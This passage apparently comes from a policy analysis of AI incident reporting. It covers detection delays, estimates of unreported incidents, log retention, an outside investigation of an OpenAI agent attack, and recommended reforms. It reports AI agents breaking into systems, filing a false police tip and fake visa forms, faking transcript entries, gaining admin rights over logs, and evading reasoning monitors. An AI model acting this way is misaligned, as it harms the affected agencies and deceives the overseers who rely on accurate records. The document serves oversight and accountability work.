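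The visa applications belong to the second kind. A State Department official said that a model had submitted one application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Anthropic told the department about them on 8 October. The department hadn't processed any of the 20 applications because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

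During an automated test on randomly selected websites, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank. The site's spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it. Anthropic said the model seemed to be producing example content for its task and not trying to mislead anyone. The company ended that testing process and added a further check to future tests.

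Neither victim could have reported what had happened. The State Department had some unfinished forms and the police had a message in a spam folder, but nothing showed that an AI model had sent either. Only Anthropic could connect them to its tests, and only because it had kept the transcripts.

Anthropic didn't name the organisations in its October report and gave less detail than usual, saying that some had asked not to be named and that it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable for a public account, as long as officials get a fuller one. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and notified every agency involved.

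### How long detection and notice took

The table shows separately how long the developer took to find each incident and how long it then took to tell the victim. The dates come from the developers, the State Department, the Philadelphia police and the Australian government's published emails. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* gives the police's dates.

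| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Developer told the victim | Days to find | Days to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 | 0 |
| Medicare break-in (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 | At least 29 |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 182 to 242 | At most 39 |
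| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | Depends on the year | 8 to 17 |

The Hugging Face row makes OpenAI look better than it should, because OpenAI staff had seen related alerts in June and Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion itself.

The year of the August visa applications is uncertain. Curi and colleagues don't give one, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the forms to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. Anthropic took more than a year to find most of the forms if those dates are right, or between three and nine weeks if the model submitted the 19 in August 2026.

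Telling the victim on the day of discovery would have shortened the delay by nine days in Philadelphia, but by at least 29 days in the Medicare case. A regulator that publishes only the total delay would hide this difference.

These figures probably understate how long detection usually takes, because the table can include only incidents that somebody has found. A July incident found by early October has a delay of about 100 days at most, while one that takes a year to find isn't in the table yet. To reduce this bias, a regulator can group incidents by when they happened and update the figures each year as older ones are found.

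### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator with two lists of incidents can use capture and recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 40% of the fish in a second catch carry marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake.

Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year and outside researchers independently find 10, of which 4 are on both lists. Developers therefore reported 4 of the 10 incidents that the researchers found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 12 reports are 40% of the total:

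$$N = \frac{12 \times 10}{4} = 30$$

The two lists together contain 18 different incidents, so about 12 more are on neither.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared three incidents, it would have been 40, and if they had shared five, it would have been 24. Matching errors can therefore change the estimate a lot. A public account that doesn't name the victim may be hard to match to a researcher's finding, and each match the regulator misses makes the estimate too high, so the regulator should match the full reports rather than the anonymised ones.

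The method also assumes that reporting an incident doesn't make researchers any more or less likely to find it. That is often false. An attack that takes a website offline is easy for researchers to find and hard for a developer to keep quiet about, whereas a failure inside a company's own network may escape both. Suppose the year really had 110 incidents, of which 10 were conspicuous:

| Type of incident | Actual number | Reported | Found by researchers | On both lists |
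|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Obscure | 100 | 4 | 5 | About 0 |
| All | 110 | 12 | 10 | About 4 |

The regulator sees the same three totals as before and again estimates 30 incidents, though there were 110. It concludes that developers reported 40% of incidents, when they reported only 11%. Whenever incidents on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, the lists overlap too much. The estimated total is then too low, and the estimated share that developers reported is too high.

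The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the researchers found 14 incidents, 8 of which developers had already reported, but left 4 of those 8 off their list because they were already known. The estimate would be 21 with the full list but is 30 with the shortened one, which makes developers look less forthcoming than they are.

For AI incidents, the first kind of bias seems more likely, because a victim's complaint can both alert researchers and push a developer to report. Developers' disclosures also tell researchers where to look. When The Decoder described METR's work, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Any that METR learned about from developers would count as matches even though METR had not found them independently. A regulator should therefore usually treat the estimated total as a minimum and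 the estimated reporting rate as a maximum.

### Keeping records and auditing them

A search of past runs can find only what was recorded, so the law should specify what records developers must keep. The Hugging Face attack shows that a list of the agents' actions isn't enough. METR found that OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR's researchers had to reconstruct the sequence. When the agents' containers (the isolated environments they worked in) reset, some of the recent record was lost. The agents also learned to fake entries, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another.

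A retention rule should therefore cover network traffic and the exact time of each action, and require a copy that agents can't reach. Hoefer notes that the October federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, but the guidance is voluntary. Developers also need to keep records long enough. If Anthropic had kept records for only six months, it might have deleted the January transcripts before it found them in August.

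An auditor can check these records without waiting for an incident, but reading a random sample won't reveal much about rare events. Anthropic's software passed over about 472 million transcripts. An auditor who read a random 3,000 of them and found no incidents could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained one. Up to about 472,000 transcripts could still contain incidents.

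Testing the search itself would be more useful. The auditor could hide 50 staged break-ins of kinds the company hasn't seen among the transcripts, and count how many the company finds. The same exercise would test monitors. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on its past incidents, those that read a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model had written persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably.

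### What METR and Redwood could see at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which outsiders examined the Hugging Face attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free access to its models, of which METR used about $400,000 worth.

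On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set. To check whether this set was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Any auditor could use this method to check whether a set of company records is complete, as long as the company keeps a second record of the same activity.

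OpenAI decided much of what the investigation could cover. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad terms of the investigation, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

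The agreement left several questions out altogether:

- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs worked
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else

Regulators and other developers would want answers to all of these questions. According to The Decoder, METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR couldn't run the OpenAI research model behind most of the attack, because the company had shut the model down and restricted access to it.

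METR also couldn't settle some questions that the agreement covered. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but a more skilful fake would be harder to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it, so METR couldn't rule out that the agents had altered or deleted messages.

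The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Another investigation could reduce this risk by having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis, if the developer allowed it.

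METR also acknowledges that its researchers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure because they wouldn't need an invitation.

Anthropic has offered METR broader terms. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

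### Hearing from people outside the company

GovAI points out that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies their agents breached. Although several jurisdictions already required reports, the official channels were missing much of what these sources knew.

Government evaluators and independent laboratories also find incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on a US Education Department website by agents apparently linked to OpenAI.

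The public has had few places to report AI incidents. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited a survey that identified only two organisations actively collecting incident reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. California now accepts such reports through its portal. But a website owner who sees odd traffic may not know that an AI agent caused it, so a regulator should accept reports from people who don't know who was responsible.

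Tips can expose misuse as well as misbehaving models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an outside tip in April 2026. The tip led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models for things other than their assigned work. The flaw had been exploitable for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

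Whistleblowers are most useful for exposing incidents that a company noticed and decided not to report, and can't help much with those nobody noticed. California's protections cover only employees who manage the most serious risks, which leaves out many people who might see an incident, such as staff at an outside testing firm. A better law would protect anyone whose work gives them access to evidence of an incident.

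A regulator that suspects concealment also needs the power to demand documents. An individual member of Congress can ask Anthropic what its staff saw before 23 July but can't force it to answer. A regulator with that power could demand every alert from the test environment, along with when it arrived and why somebody closed it. This would be a good way to tell whether the company failed to notice a problem or noticed it and failed to report it. The request has to be specific, though, and the regulator may need a tip or a victim's complaint to know what to ask for.

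### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief of 18 September recommends seven changes to the reporting rules in the US states and the EU. Most of them address at least one of the three failures.

| Recommendation | Failure it addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Noticed but not reported | Companies can't stay silent because nobody came to harm |
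| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Noticed but not reported | Unreleased models come under the same duty |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Incomplete report | Outsiders can test the company's account of the cause |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Not noticed | Victims can trace an agent and alert its developer |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Not noticed; incomplete report | Later searches and investigations have something to examine |
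| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Noticed but not reported; incomplete report | Honesty costs the company less |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | None of the three | Companies act on reports they have already made |

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face attack under California's law. Independent investigation would fill a gap in Europe, where OpenAI notified the authorities but the rules didn't require an outside investigation.

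Better attribution would have helped the Philadelphia police. A developer could, for example, send its agents' traffic through internet addresses registered with the regulator. This would work best for agents that keep to that route. During the Hugging Face attack, agents reached the internet through a cloud server that another company's customer had rented, so their traffic wouldn't have come from a registered address.

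None of the seven recommendations directly requires developers to search their past runs, although Anthropic found its October cases that way. A company could therefore keep all the logs the law requires without ever reading them. A regulator could require a search on a fixed date each year and after any alert about a new kind of incident at another developer.

### Judging whether a scheme works

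A regulator should publish the typical time from incident to detection separately from the typical time from detection to notification. Because some incidents take years to emerge, it could also publish the share of each quarter's incidents that developers detected within 90 days. A company that doesn't look for incidents will find few, so the regulator needs to publish these figures alongside the amount of activity the company monitored.

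Both the list of incidents and the individual reports can be incomplete. Capture and recapture gives a rough estimate of how complete the list is. For individual reports, the regulator can compare the first version with what investigators later establish, and count how often the cause or the number of victims was wrong. It shouldn't penalise honest corrections such as Anthropic's in September, or companies will defend their first guess.

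**Fixes at other developers.** The number of alerts a regulator sends is easy to count but is a poor measure of safety. Suppose it warns ten developers about a faulty test setting. Eight check for it, four find it and three correct it. The regulator should follow up with the two that didn't check and the one that left the fault in place. The best example so far didn't need a regulator. Within nine days of OpenAI admitting its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had searched its own runs and published three incidents.

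**Repeat incidents** show whether the fixes worked. The regulator should count them per agent run, because a company that runs ten times as many agents will have more accidents even if each run is equally safe. Developers can also retest a model without waiting for another accident. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about how far those results apply outside the simulation.

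The number of reports is by itself a poor measure of how many incidents happen, because it also depends on how many developers notice and disclose. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a scheme's first year, and developers notice 30 and report 12. The next year 80 happen, and developers notice 48 and report 36. Reports have tripled, although incidents have fallen by a fifth.

A rise in reports may mean that developers are reporting a larger share of incidents or that more incidents are happening. To find out which, a regulator can look at the incidents that outsiders discover. If developers had already reported 4 out of 10 of these in the first year and 9 out of 12 in the next, the reporting rate has probably improved from 40% to 75%. If the rate has stayed at 40% while reports have tripled, there are probably more incidents. A fall in reports needs the same check, since developers may have fixed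 the problems or stopped looking for them.
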